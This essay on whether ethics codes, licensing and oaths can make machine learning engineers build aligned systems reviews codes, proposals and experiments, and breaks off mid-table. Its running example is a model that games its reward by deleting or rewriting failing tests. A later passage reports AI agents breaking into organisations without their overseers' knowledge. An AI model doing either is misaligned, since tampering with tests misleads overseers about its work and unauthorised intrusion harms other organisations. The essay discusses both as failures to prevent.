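# Can professional ethics codes make machine learning engineers build aligned systems?

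## Codes, licences and discipline in engineering and computing

A professional code of ethics is a written statement by a professional body or an employer of how its members or staff must or should behave. Medicine, law and civil engineering back their codes with licensure, a legal rule that only licence holders may do certain work, and with disciplinary bodies, which are boards or committees that can investigate practitioners and warn, fine, suspend or expel them. Computing societies have published ethical guidance since the 1960s, but a programmer can spend a whole career without joining one, holding a licence or being subject to a disciplinary body. Some people now propose to extend codes, licensure and disciplinary bodies to machine learning practitioners, meaning the people who design, train, test or deploy machine learning systems, whatever their job title.

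The hope is that a professional code would prevent alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues or does something its developers did not intend and would not approve. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes its tests. The developers want working programs, but the model can also earn the reward by deleting a failing test or rewriting it so that anything passes. If that is easier, training will favour it, even though nobody asked for a model that tampers with tests and perhaps nobody was careless. When a beam fails, investigators can compare the engineer's calculation with an accepted method, but there may be no accepted method against which to compare the model's training. A code can address only what people did, including whether someone looked at the logs, understood them, told a manager, and refused to approve the release.

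### Codes for people and rules for models

AI companies also write rules of behaviour for their models, and sometimes call them codes too. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct and opened a consultation on constraints for training and deploying models, as Daws reported in *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are similar documents. Microsoft has a separate code of conduct for customers who build applications on its AI services, which requires them, for example, to put technical controls on inputs and outputs.

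In the example above, it would be an alignment failure if the model broke the rule "do not alter the tests", and misconduct if a practitioner broke the rule "report it when the model alters the tests". The two kinds of rule can be connected, since publishing a rule for the model gives colleagues and outsiders something to compare its behaviour with. But a company can write excellent rules for its model without holding its employees to any.

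### Clauses that inspire, advise or bind

Codes for people mix clauses of very different force. Some are only meant to inspire. The Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM (2018), begins the principles of its current code with the duty to "contribute to society and to human well-being", which is too broad for any committee to find someone in breach of it. Other clauses give advice on how to approach a hard decision but leave the decision to the professional. For example, ACM advises that a professional "should carefully assess relevant aspects of the situation" before reporting a risk.

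A clause is enforceable if a board can check it against facts. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has several such clauses, including one that engineers "shall not affix their signatures to any plans" on subjects in which they lack competence. A board can check whether an engineer signed a plan and look up the engineer's training. Besides precise wording, enforcement requires somebody with the power to punish violations and the will to use it.

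ACM, which lists versions of its guidance from 1966, 1972, 1992 and 2018, has moved back and forth on enforcement. *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, course notes by Kremer that summarise a 1993 article on the code, reports that the 1972 version followed the older model of listing violations and threatening sanctions. ACM and many other societies then struggled to run ethics reviews, and concluded that self-regulation depends mostly on the consensus and commitment of members. So in the next version ACM (1992) called adherence "largely a voluntary matter", though it kept expulsion for gross misconduct. ACM's ethics committee later described the change as a move from monitoring members to educating them (*Making a Positive Impact*, Communications of the ACM). The 2018 revision partly restored the emphasis on enforcement. ACM describes the present code as a basis for "remediation when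 violations occur", and asks members who recognise a breach to consider reporting it.

### What the codes ask

The main codes barely differ on public safety. NSPE and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) both tell members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". ACM makes the public good the paramount consideration. The 1999 *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint code of ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, puts the public interest above the interests of client and employer. The codes differ more on competence, reporting, and whom they address.

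| Code | Competence | Reporting danger | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 1992 | Acquire and maintain it; help to set standards for it | Report signs of danger that might do serious damage; if superiors do not act, it may be necessary to blow the whistle | ACM members |
| ACM/IEEE-CS, 1999 | Be qualified for each project by education, training and experience | Disclose actual or potential danger to "appropriate persons or authorities" | Anyone who claims or aspires to be a software engineer |
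| ACM, 2018 | Tell the employer or client about any missing expertise | Report any signs of risk that might result in harm; if leaders do not act, it may be necessary to blow the whistle | All computing professionals, with discipline for members only |
| NSPE, 2019 | Take only work that education or experience qualifies one for; sign only within one's competence | When overruled and life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | NSPE members |
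| IEEE, 2020 | Take on tasks only if qualified, or after full disclosure of limitations | Disclose promptly any factors that might endanger the public or the environment | IEEE members |

ACM's 1992 code introduced a duty to report dangers that might cause "serious personal or social damage", and in 2018 ACM widened the duty to any risk of harm. *Codes of Ethics*, a textbook appendix from the 1990s, summarises an earlier ACM code with the same form as the 1972 version. Members were to consider the public's health, privacy and general welfare, and to accept only work for which they were qualified, but the summary includes no duty to report a dangerous system.

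NSPE's version is narrower and harder to evade. It applies when someone overrules the engineer, and a further rule requires an engineer whose client insists on plans that do not meet the applicable standards to notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. For a bridge, the proper authority is usually a building department or a licensing board, but none of these codes specifies who the "appropriate" recipient of a warning about a model would be. The ACM and NSPE codes and the joint software engineering code also direct practitioners to keep an employer's secrets, with exceptions. ACM's exception lets a member disclose confidential information as evidence of a violation, but only to appropriate authorities, and it is again unclear who those would be for a model.

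Two clauses come close to covering alignment failure. Under the joint ACM/IEEE-CS code, software engineers should approve software only with a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. The model that tampers with tests does pass them, so whether the clause rules it out depends on what counts as "appropriate". A newer clause, in ACM's own code, asks for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. A system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, or "should not be deployed". Read literally, that covers most of the large models now on sale. But ACM does not define "frequent" or "reliably", so a practitioner accused under the clause would have an easy defence. ACM partly concedes the problem elsewhere in its code. It says that computing professionals have a duty to see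 that someone develops a standard of care (the level of skill and caution that a court or board expects of a competent member of the occupation) where none exists.

### Whom the codes bind

ACM expects nearly 100,000 members to follow its code, according to its 2018 announcement in Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. The code is written for all computing professionals, but its penalties apply only to ACM members. Under ACM's enforcement procedures as of August 2022, a complaint should normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee screens it, and a preliminary inquiry follows. If the accused member rejects the proposed remedy, the case can go to ACM's Council, which can impose a sanction only if it finds a violation more likely than not and three-quarters of all Council members vote for the sanction. Sanctions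 range from a letter of admonishment through bans from conferences and publications to expulsion, but computing societies rarely impose them.

ACM's disciplinary process seems unlikely to have much effect on an AI company. The chair and ACM's chief executive may decline a complaint when another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in it, and an employer whose model misbehaved would nearly always have one. Practitioners who have never joined ACM face no penalty, and members it expels can keep working. A ban on publishing with ACM would also matter less than it seems, because the leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, do not belong to ACM.

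IEEE and NSPE also address their members. NSPE adds a note that working inside a corporation excuses nobody, because real persons perform professional services and set company policies. In Britain, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) has just overhauled its code for members, citing the rise of AI as one of the reasons. Membership of all these societies is voluntary, and legal force comes from the licence instead.

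### Licences, seals and the industrial exemption

In the United States, states and territories license engineers. According to Building Design+Construction, a licensed professional engineer, or PE, has earned an accredited four-year degree, passed a fundamentals exam, practised for four years in training and then passed a second exam. The licence holder is subject to the state's licensing law and rules of professional conduct, which are separate from NSPE's code. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions*, a position statement last revised in 2023, describes the resulting duties to the public as enforceable.

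Certification is weaker than licensing because it is voluntary, and people without it may still do the work. For example, cloud-computing companies sell certification exams in machine learning. Passing one may help someone get a job, but losing the certification would not bar anyone from the field.

A licensed engineer has a seal, a stamp with the engineer's registration number that goes on drawings and specifications next to a signature. By sealing a drawing, the engineer takes personal responsibility for it. NSPE forbids members to sign plans that they neither prepared nor directed. One engineer may seal the documents for an entire project, but only if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed their own parts. This works because a building's plans can be divided into foundations, frame and wiring, each with its own author. A large model can't be divided this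 way. The tampering model's behaviour came from the training data, the reward and the tests together, and those may be the work of dozens of people.

Most American engineers never seal any work, because state laws contain an "industrial exemption" under which engineers who work for manufacturers and similar firms generally need no licence. A columnist in Design World writes that the exemption usually covers an engineer at a private firm whose products sell outside the state, and that the great majority of practising US engineers hold no licence. By NSPE's count, 53 states and territories have such exemptions, to varying degrees. According to *Why We Do Not See a Licensed Automobile Engineer?*, a piece by the exam-preparation company School of PE, the exemption is why automobile engineering is not among the disciplines in which an engineer can take the PE exam.

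Engineers disagree about whether the exemptions are sensible. NSPE wants to abolish them, arguing that the public is safest when someone in the chain of decisions has both the expertise and an overriding duty to safety. A public affairs arm of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers supported the exemptions in a statement that the chemical engineers' institute endorsed (ASME, 2014). The ASME arm offered to reconsider if most state boards would recognise one another's licences more easily and align their continuing education requirements, and it wanted any repeal to protect the jobs of engineers already in post. Both positions serve an interest, since NSPE represents licence holders and the exemptions save manufacturers trouble.

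As of the end of 2025, nobody needed a personal licence to train or release an AI model in the United States or the European Union. The AI laws passed by then regulated companies and products. US licensing boards offered a software engineering exam for some years but dropped it because too few people took it. An AI developer that sells its models across the country looks much more like a car maker than a firm of structural engineers, so even a new licence for machine learning would change little if legislators left the industrial exemption in place.

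### Four links from a code to a system

A code can produce an aligned system only if the practitioner knows the code, judges by it and acts on that judgement, and the action then changes the system. In the running example, the engineer must know that she ought to report risks, recognise the deleted tests as a risk rather than a curiosity, and tell someone with authority or withhold her approval. The company must then retrain the model or hold it back.

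The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the four links held in four cases out of five, given that the earlier ones had held, the chain would hold in about two out of five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Those numbers are only an illustration, and the real ones surely differ from link to link. In Communications of the ACM, ACM's ethics committee described problems at both ends of the chain. It wrote that a code in the unread appendix of a book has little influence, and that many software developers now have less individual control over what a project will do. AI adds another difficulty at the last link, because a team may agree that a behaviour is bad but not know how to train it away, in which case all it can do is delay.

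Different kinds of study provide evidence about different links. Surveys and interviews can show whether practitioners know a code, and what they believe stops them from following it. Vignette experiments test judgement by having people read a short scenario and say what they would do. If half of them see a code first and the two groups' answers do not differ, the code has probably not changed their judgement. What people say they would do is poor evidence of what they do, so evidence about the third link has to come from behaviour when something is at stake, either in experiments where participants can cheat for money or in records of who reported a fraud and who kept quiet.

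Testing the fourth link requires data on outcomes. Case reports can show in detail how a warning reached a manager and went no further, but not how often that happens. A natural experiment uses a change of law or rule, made for other reasons, to compare people affected by the change with people who were not. If a state tightens its licensing law and the quality of work improves more than in neighbouring states, the stricter law probably had some effect. Such a study can measure the effect of the whole chain, but it seldom shows which link was responsible. A licence might improve quality merely by keeping weak candidates out, without changing how licence holders behave.

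## Theory: why a professional code might work, and why it might not

Theories of professional ethics mostly concern the third of the four links, the step from judgement to action. An engineer may know that a model deletes the tests it should pass and think it wrong to release the model, but still say nothing because her employer wants to ship it. A theory has to explain why a code would lead her to speak up.

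The most developed attempt for AI is *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. It proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. Others have called for an oath, including the surgeon Dana Suskind in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025). Sharma uses "oath" mostly as a figure of speech for a set of institutions.

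### Sharma's case for a licensed profession

Sharma attributes harmful AI to engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Her first example is from 2020, when developers produced hundreds of medical AI tools for Covid-19 within months. Reviewers found basic errors in the tools' training and testing. None was ready for patients, though some hospitals were already using them. Under Sharma's scheme, such errors would be malpractice, and an engineer could lose her livelihood over them. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, which a court judges against the profession's own standard of care.

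A federal board would issue the licences and decide which jobs need one. Training a model would count as AI engineering, but Sharma leaves it to the board to decide whether collecting the data or testing the model counts too. Candidates would take accredited degrees with compulsory courses in safety and ethics, which very few AI degrees now include. The profession would write its own technical standards, in far more detail than today's codes. Sharma's example is psychiatry's diagnostic manual. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, testing drafts in the field and inviting public criticism. Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which could order retraining, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence. Sharma prefers this self-policing to detailed regulation because she thinks governments know too little about AI engineering, move too slowly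 and listen too much to lobbyists.

The most important effect of a licence on alignment failures would be to give engineers grounds for refusing an order. A hospital can't require a doctor to see twice as many patients a day if that would mean negligent care. In the same way, Sharma argues, if the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to release one. Engineers could dissent from a top-down order "without having to resign", she told Gosier (2026) in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*. Sharma also expects companies to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a reason not to issue such orders. An engineer who had followed accepted practice would also have a defence in court, because judges and juries in malpractice cases defer to the customs of the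 profession and allow for more than one respectable school of thought.

Sharma also proposes a way to assign responsibility when dozens of people shape a single model. After a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981 and killed 114 people, the primary engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the design. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held the engineer whose seal approves a design responsible for every structural element in it. Sharma suggests that a professional body for AI could likewise hold whoever gives a product final approval responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests. This would certainly identify someone to discipline for the model that tampers with its tests. But nobody can check a trained model by recalculating it, as a structural engineer can do with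 a colleague's beam before sealing the drawing.

The scheme fits alignment failures imperfectly in other ways, perhaps because Sharma designed it to address misinformation, racial bias and chatbots that talk people into hurting themselves. She told Gosier that she had not expected "rogue AI" so soon. Gosier describes AI agents that hacked into organisations without their overseers' approval or, at the time, knowledge, including OpenAI agents that broke into the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Sharma would license only commercial work, exempting research labs and open-source communities because, she argues, a physician doing laboratory research is not practising medicine. Yet a model can learn to tamper with tests, or attack another company's computers, before anyone sells it.

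Sharma also sorts failures into technical errors, which training and standards would reduce, and ethical errors, which a sense of duty would reduce. But a competent and conscientious engineer can still train a model that cheats. The licence would matter once she has seen the cheating and has to decide what to do.

### Refusing together

If an engineer refuses a task, a licence does not stop the company from asking another engineer. The philosopher Michael Davis addressed this problem in his 1991 essay *Thinking Like an Engineer*, which the Online Ethics Center reissued in 2009. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992), a teaching module, sets out the same argument step by step.

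On one view, a professional code is a kind of contract between professionals. Without a code, an engineer who thinks a design is dangerous can object only as a private person. Her employer may treat her qualms as a defect, like a tendency to make mistakes, and replace her with someone who has none, so she is under great pressure to keep quiet. If putting public safety first is part of what it means to be an engineer, she can object as an engineer, and her replacement would object too. The code protects each engineer from the pressure to cut corners by making it reasonably likely that most of the others will not take advantage of her good conduct.

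The module applies this to Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger. Lund opposed the launch in January 1986 until his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest he could have replied that a company that wanted a vice-president who thought like a manager should not have hired an engineer. They accept that this reply has force only if other engineers would give it too, and say that the code would be "a dead letter" if engineers did not generally follow it. As evidence that engineers do follow it, they cite Thiokol's own engineers, who unanimously recommended against the launch. That is rather weak evidence, since the practice of following the code failed in the same case as soon as Lund changed his mind.

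How much a code can do by itself depends on what engineers want. Some would gladly refuse if they could count on the others to refuse too, and a code only has to give them that confidence. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Other engineers would prefer to keep the bonus while everyone else refused. Luegenbiehl and Davis recognise this temptation and answer that Lund could not justify making an exception of himself. But people often do things they can't justify, so for these engineers the code needs sanctions.

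A few engineers willing to comply are enough to defeat a joint refusal. Suppose a company asks ten qualified engineers in turn to carry out an order, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Even if each had a 99 percent chance of refusing, the company would find someone willing about one time in ten.

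An AI company is in one respect a promising place for a joint refusal, because few people have ever trained a leading model and the company can't quickly replace a team that says no. But machine learning practitioners have no common identity to appeal to. In an encyclopedia entry on engineering ethics, Davis writes that engineers commit themselves to the code by claiming to be engineers, even if they never promised to follow it. Many people who train models come from mathematics or physics and call themselves researchers, so it is unclear what, if anything, they have committed themselves to.

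Davis and Sharma disagree about whether a profession needs licences. Davis thinks it needs only a practice of cooperating to serve an ideal, and that official recognition can come later or not at all. Sharma thinks that engineers will not keep to standards that carry no penalties, and that US courts will refuse to judge AI engineers by a professional standard of care unless they are licensed. Davis's approach might be enough if most practitioners lack only confidence in one another, but it won't be if a substantial minority would break the code.

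### Four things that medicine has

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacked four things that make medicine's principles work as well as they do: common aims and duties to a client, a professional history, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and legal accountability.

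Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put their patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Mittelstadt wrote that companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, so public and private interests end up competing. This has changed a little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have organised themselves as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. But the directors' duty doesn't give the engineer who trains a model any duty to the people who use it.

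Still, this difference matters less than it seems. Civil engineers have no patient either, but their codes put the strangers who walk under what they build ahead of the developer who pays them. Sharma describes how courts came to let outsiders who relied on a careless audit sue the accountant, even though the accountant's only client was the audited company. Legislators or courts could create a similar duty for AI engineers.

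A professional history like medicine's is harder to supply. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the profession's rules changed most after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt found no comparable turning points in AI, whose developers come from many disciplines and may never see the effects of their decisions. By 2026 AI has had alarming incidents, but an incident changes a profession only if somebody turns it into specific duties. The responses Gosier reports are a self-policing agreement between AI company leaders and the White House, and calls for a "kill switch" and other regulation, but neither gives practitioners a new duty.

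Sharma reads medicine's history differently. She notes that in the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons probed open wounds with bare hands after wiping their noses. Physicians raised their standards because patients were suing them in large numbers. In an interview that Fordham University published in November 2024, she added that doctors had at first lobbied against licensing. So licences and lawsuits may produce a shared professional culture rather than require one. But that took decades in medicine, and Sharma says professionalising AI could take years.

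On methods, Mittelstadt points out that reasonable people understand words like "fairness" in conflicting ways, so they can agree on the word without agreeing on what the product should do. Someone has to turn the principle into a norm and the norm into a technical requirement, and justify each step separately. Medicine does this through ethics committees, precedents and hospital policies. In 2019, the methods for AI were still mostly confined to universities. They helped people discuss values but didn't ensure that the finished system respected them.

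Alignment failures present nearly the opposite problem. Hardly anyone disputes that a model asked to fix software should leave the tests alone. AI companies have also become better at writing down what they want, and documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec turn broad principles into descriptions of behaviour. But the companies have no reliable way to make a model comply and no agreed test of whether it does. Sharma answers such doubts by arguing that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and that a standard is worth having even if it only prohibits the worst practices. The second point seems right, but the first is less persuasive because a drug whose mechanism is unknown has normally been through trials that measured its effects on patients.

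Individuals' legal accountability has changed very little since Mittelstadt wrote, and expulsion from ACM or IEEE still doesn't stop anyone from working. Sharma's proposed licence would remove this difference directly. Mittelstadt also recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with systems such as police facial recognition.

Sharma and Mittelstadt disagree about who controls an AI system. Sharma calls engineers the "people with the actual power to shape AI". Mittelstadt writes that the institutions that employ developers will always constrain them, and that professional codes conveniently direct attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical businesses. Both could be right about different stages of the work, since a practitioner who designs a model's reward has a great deal of control over what it learns but may have almost none over whether the company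 releases it.

### Incumbents at home and rivals abroad

Sharma told the Fordham interviewer that the biggest criticism of her paper is that licensing boards restrict competition. Established members of a profession sit on its board, and they can charge more if fewer people enter the profession. Some requirements are hard to explain otherwise. US cosmetologists, for example, must train for ten times as many days on average as emergency medical technicians.

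Sharma replies that a board's design can limit the damage. At least half the seats could go to people who do not practise AI engineering, and a separate agency could enforce the standards, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accountants. A 2015 Supreme Court decision already lets the Federal Trade Commission bring antitrust cases against licensing boards that the state does not actively supervise. Sharma adds that even severe critics of licensing accept it where customers can't judge the quality of the work, as is the case with AI. She also thinks a licence would help newcomers, since an engineer could keep it after leaving a large company and show it to investors.

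These replies deal with engineers who want to keep out other engineers, but in AI the more worrying incumbents are companies. According to a Stanford University count cited by Sharma, industry produced 32 significant machine learning systems in 2022 and universities produced three. The people best qualified to write a standard for training large models would therefore come mostly from the companies that train them, however many lay members sat on the board. Sharma criticises conventional regulation because large firms can afford to comply and small ones can't. Large firms could also more easily afford malpractice insurance and licensed staff.

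A company could also respond to a strict American licence by moving the work abroad. AI teams are often multinational already, as Mittelstadt notes, so it might not have to relocate anyone. Sharma wants a federal licence because the technology crosses borders so easily, but a federal licence would only stop companies from choosing the most lenient state. In the Fordham interview, she answered the related worry that licensing would discourage innovation by saying that fewer products would be acceptable as long as research stayed free.

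Asked whether government should slow AI development, Sharma told Gosier that the United States would not slow down unless its competitors agreed to, because comparably powerful models were coming out of China. She was not discussing licences, but the same reasoning applies to them, and it supports the objection more than it answers it. A partial remedy would be to require a licensed engineer's approval before a model could be sold in America, wherever it was built, just as a surgeon who trained abroad needs an American licence to operate there. This would cover foreign companies with American customers, but not models that developers post online for anyone to download.

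### The price of refusing

A simple condition puts these arguments on a common scale. Let R be what an engineer loses by refusing a harmful instruction, such as her job or her shares in the company. If she obeys, there is a chance p that she will face a sanction of size S, and she also bears a moral cost M for having done something she thinks wrong. With everything in dollars, she refuses when

R < p × S + M.

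Suppose that refusing would cost her 2 million dollars of equity, roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. Suppose also that a sanction would cost her 5 million dollars in damages and lost earnings, and that the chance of one is 1 percent. Her expected loss from a sanction is then 0.01 × 5 million, or 50,000 dollars, a fortieth of what she would lose by refusing. If M is zero, p would have to be 40 percent for that expected loss to equal R.

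Each of the usual reforms changes a different term. The table shows how much each reform would have to change its term on its own, starting from the example where M is zero.

| Reform | Term it moves | Value in the example | Value at which refusing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger enforcement | p | 1 percent | 40 percent |
| Heavier liability | S | 5 million dollars | 200 million dollars |
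| Whistleblower protection | R | 2 million dollars | 50,000 dollars |
| A code of ethics | M | 0 | 1.95 million dollars |

None of these reforms looks achievable alone. Hardly any engineer has 200 million dollars to lose, so beyond some point raising the penalty has no further effect. If the reforms were combined, each could be much smaller. If enforcement raised p to 10 percent and whistleblower protection saved three-quarters of her equity, both sides of the condition would equal 500,000 dollars, and any moral cost at all would make refusing the better choice.

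The terms also affect one another. The malpractice insurance that Sharma expects employers to buy would lower S for the engineer, because the insurer would pay the damages and her main fear would be losing her licence. The pressure would then have to come from the employer, through higher premiums. A code with precise clauses would raise both p and M, because a board could prove a breach more easily. If Davis is right, a code that engineers generally follow also lowers R, because a company gains little by dismissing someone whose replacement would refuse too.

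For alignment failures, the chance of punishment, p, is probably low because several things must happen first. Suppose the misbehaviour comes to light half the time, investigators trace it to a particular engineer in a fifth of those cases, and a board finds a breach in a tenth of those. Then p is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but because the probabilities multiply, a tough board might change little if nobody can trace a model's behaviour to a decision. A severe penalty could even do harm by tempting engineers not to look at the logs, unless the standard of care required it.

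Moral cost is the hardest term to estimate, and it varies greatly from person to person. Some engineers would give up millions rather than release a system they thought dangerous, while others would feel no guilt about releasing it. A manager who knows the team can give the task to someone in the second group.

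## Controlled experiments on codes, reminders and oaths

A controlled experiment can show whether a code makes people more reluctant to do harm, because chance alone decides which participants see the code. Very few researchers have tried this with software developers. Most of the randomised evidence comes from students, bank employees, and people paid small sums to play games online.

### Showing developers the ACM code

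McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran the most direct test in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and, through a survey company, 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code's 2018 text, and could open the full version in another tab.

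Everyone then read 11 vignettes in random order and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Many came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on a question-and-answer site, about matters such as collecting users' data, cutting corners on code and being honest with customers. The researchers favoured vignettes on which pilot participants had disagreed, because people don't need a code to make easy choices. The code made no statistically significant difference to the students' or the professionals' answers on any vignette.

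One vignette resembled the Volkswagen affair, in which the company's diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the ethics code, 21 would build such software, as would 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. (The published results label the actions only as A and B, but A must be building the software. At least 19 students declined to build it and only 16 did not choose B, so B can't have meant building it.) Overall, 40 percent of the professionals were willing to cheat the regulator, although 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

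Afterwards the researchers asked whether any of the vignettes had reminded participants of a news story. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would build the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases might therefore influence developers more than a code does. But students were not randomly assigned to remember the scandal, and those who already cared about ethics may have been more likely both to remember it and to refuse. Only one professional mentioned it, so the professionals' answers can't show whether the suggestion is right.

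A more recent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), gives some reason for doubt. Of 201 developers who work with AI coding agents, 147 knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving such agents. These 147 were no more careful than the others when an agent asked them to approve an action. This is also only a correlation, and the heaviest users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without checking them.

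### How large an effect the study could have missed

The experiment was too small to support the headline of the university's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent.

If half of the professionals would choose the worse action without a code, the standard error of the gap between groups of 49 and 56 people is √(0.25/49 + 0.25/56), or about 9.8 percentage points. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 27 points, so the code would have had to change the answers of more than a quarter of the professionals. McNamara and colleagues also rightly corrected for testing 11 vignettes at once. If the code affected only one vignette,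 the correction would raise the required gap to about 36 points.

The results for the emissions vignette are compatible with a large effect in either direction. Professionals who had seen the code were 5 percentage points more likely to cheat, with a 95 percent interval from 13 points less likely to 24 points more likely. A code that stopped 13 in every hundred developers from building such software would be extremely good value, since showing someone a page of text costs almost nothing. On a vignette about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who had seen the code chose option A, against 50 percent of those who had not. That gap is probably due to chance, because one or two large gaps are likely among so many comparisons, but a real effect of that size would have produced the same result.

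The control group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards. So the experiment compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics, and may have found no difference because both had the same effect. It is also unclear how closely the professionals read the code, because the researchers tracked only the students' visits to the page with the full text, leaving out the professionals for privacy reasons.

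The study does make it hard to believe that reading the ACM code transforms developers' judgement. An effect of 40 points would very probably have shown up somewhere. The conditions also favoured the code in one respect, because participants read it minutes before answering and risked nothing by giving the virtuous answer.

Earlier work does not settle whether a smaller effect exists. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (1998), in which Cleek and Leonard gave seven scenarios to 150 business students and concluded that corporate codes did not influence their decisions. But McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect. This count probably overstates the evidence for codes, because journals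 have tended to prefer positive results. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the McNamara experiment on a larger group of developers, or on people who train models.

### Reminders and signatures

A vignette measures what people say when they lose nothing by being honest. Other researchers have tempted participants with real money, and the history of that research gives reason to distrust small experiments with striking results.

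In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that a moral reminder could stop people from cheating. Participants searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to exactly 10, and two people chosen at random would receive 10 dollars for each grid they reported solving. Some participants could keep their answer sheets and report any number they liked. Among these, people who had just tried to list ten books from high school claimed 4.22 grids on average, while people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77. When participants had to hand in their answers and couldn't cheat, the two groups solved about the same number, 3.06 and 3.12.

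The whole experiment had 229 participants across four conditions. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated it in 25 laboratories, using a protocol the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis, of 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, those who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who had recalled books, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Even the largest reduction in that interval, 0.09, is a small fraction of the original reduction of 1.45.

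The idea that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top fared even worse. A 2012 paper, which shared two authors with the Ten Commandments study, reported that people cheated less if they signed a statement of honesty before filling in a form rather than after. Governments spent time and money putting the idea into practice. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then found no effect in six studies with a total of 5,794 participants. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper were on the team. One of the six studies directly repeated a laboratory experiment from that paper, with 1,235 people instead of 101.

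The 2012 paper also contained a field study of 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who reported how far they had driven. When Kristal and colleagues re-examined the data, they found that the two groups' odometer readings already differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, a gap that random assignment was very unlikely to produce. Data Colada's blog post *Clusterfake* states that the field study contains fabricated data but does not establish who fabricated them. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Mazar's note on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where researchers document the data behind joint papers.

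The failed results are narrow in scope. Recalling the Ten Commandments is a very indirect way to discourage someone from inflating a score, and Kristal and colleagues stress that they tested where people sign, not whether honour codes or oaths work. Still, both findings had been among the best-known evidence that a light reminder of ethics changes behaviour. They no longer support the idea that putting a copy of the code on the wall, or a signature box at the top of the release form, would make AI engineers more careful.

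### Which oaths reduce cheating

Oaths have stronger experimental support. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 124 effects in which oaths, pledges and honour codes made people somewhat more honest. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations, but it fell to as little as 0.14 after a correction for missing negative results. The studies also differed so much in wording and setting that it was hard to tell why some oaths worked and others did not.

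Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths in one experiment with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income and paid 35 percent of the reported amount as a tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could report less than they had earned. One group took no oath, and each of the other groups saw a different one, which people accepted by ticking a box or typing it out.

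People reported an average of 82.3 percent of their income without an oath and 86.2 percent with an oath of any kind. The table gives some of the individual results.

| Distinctive wording of the oath | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
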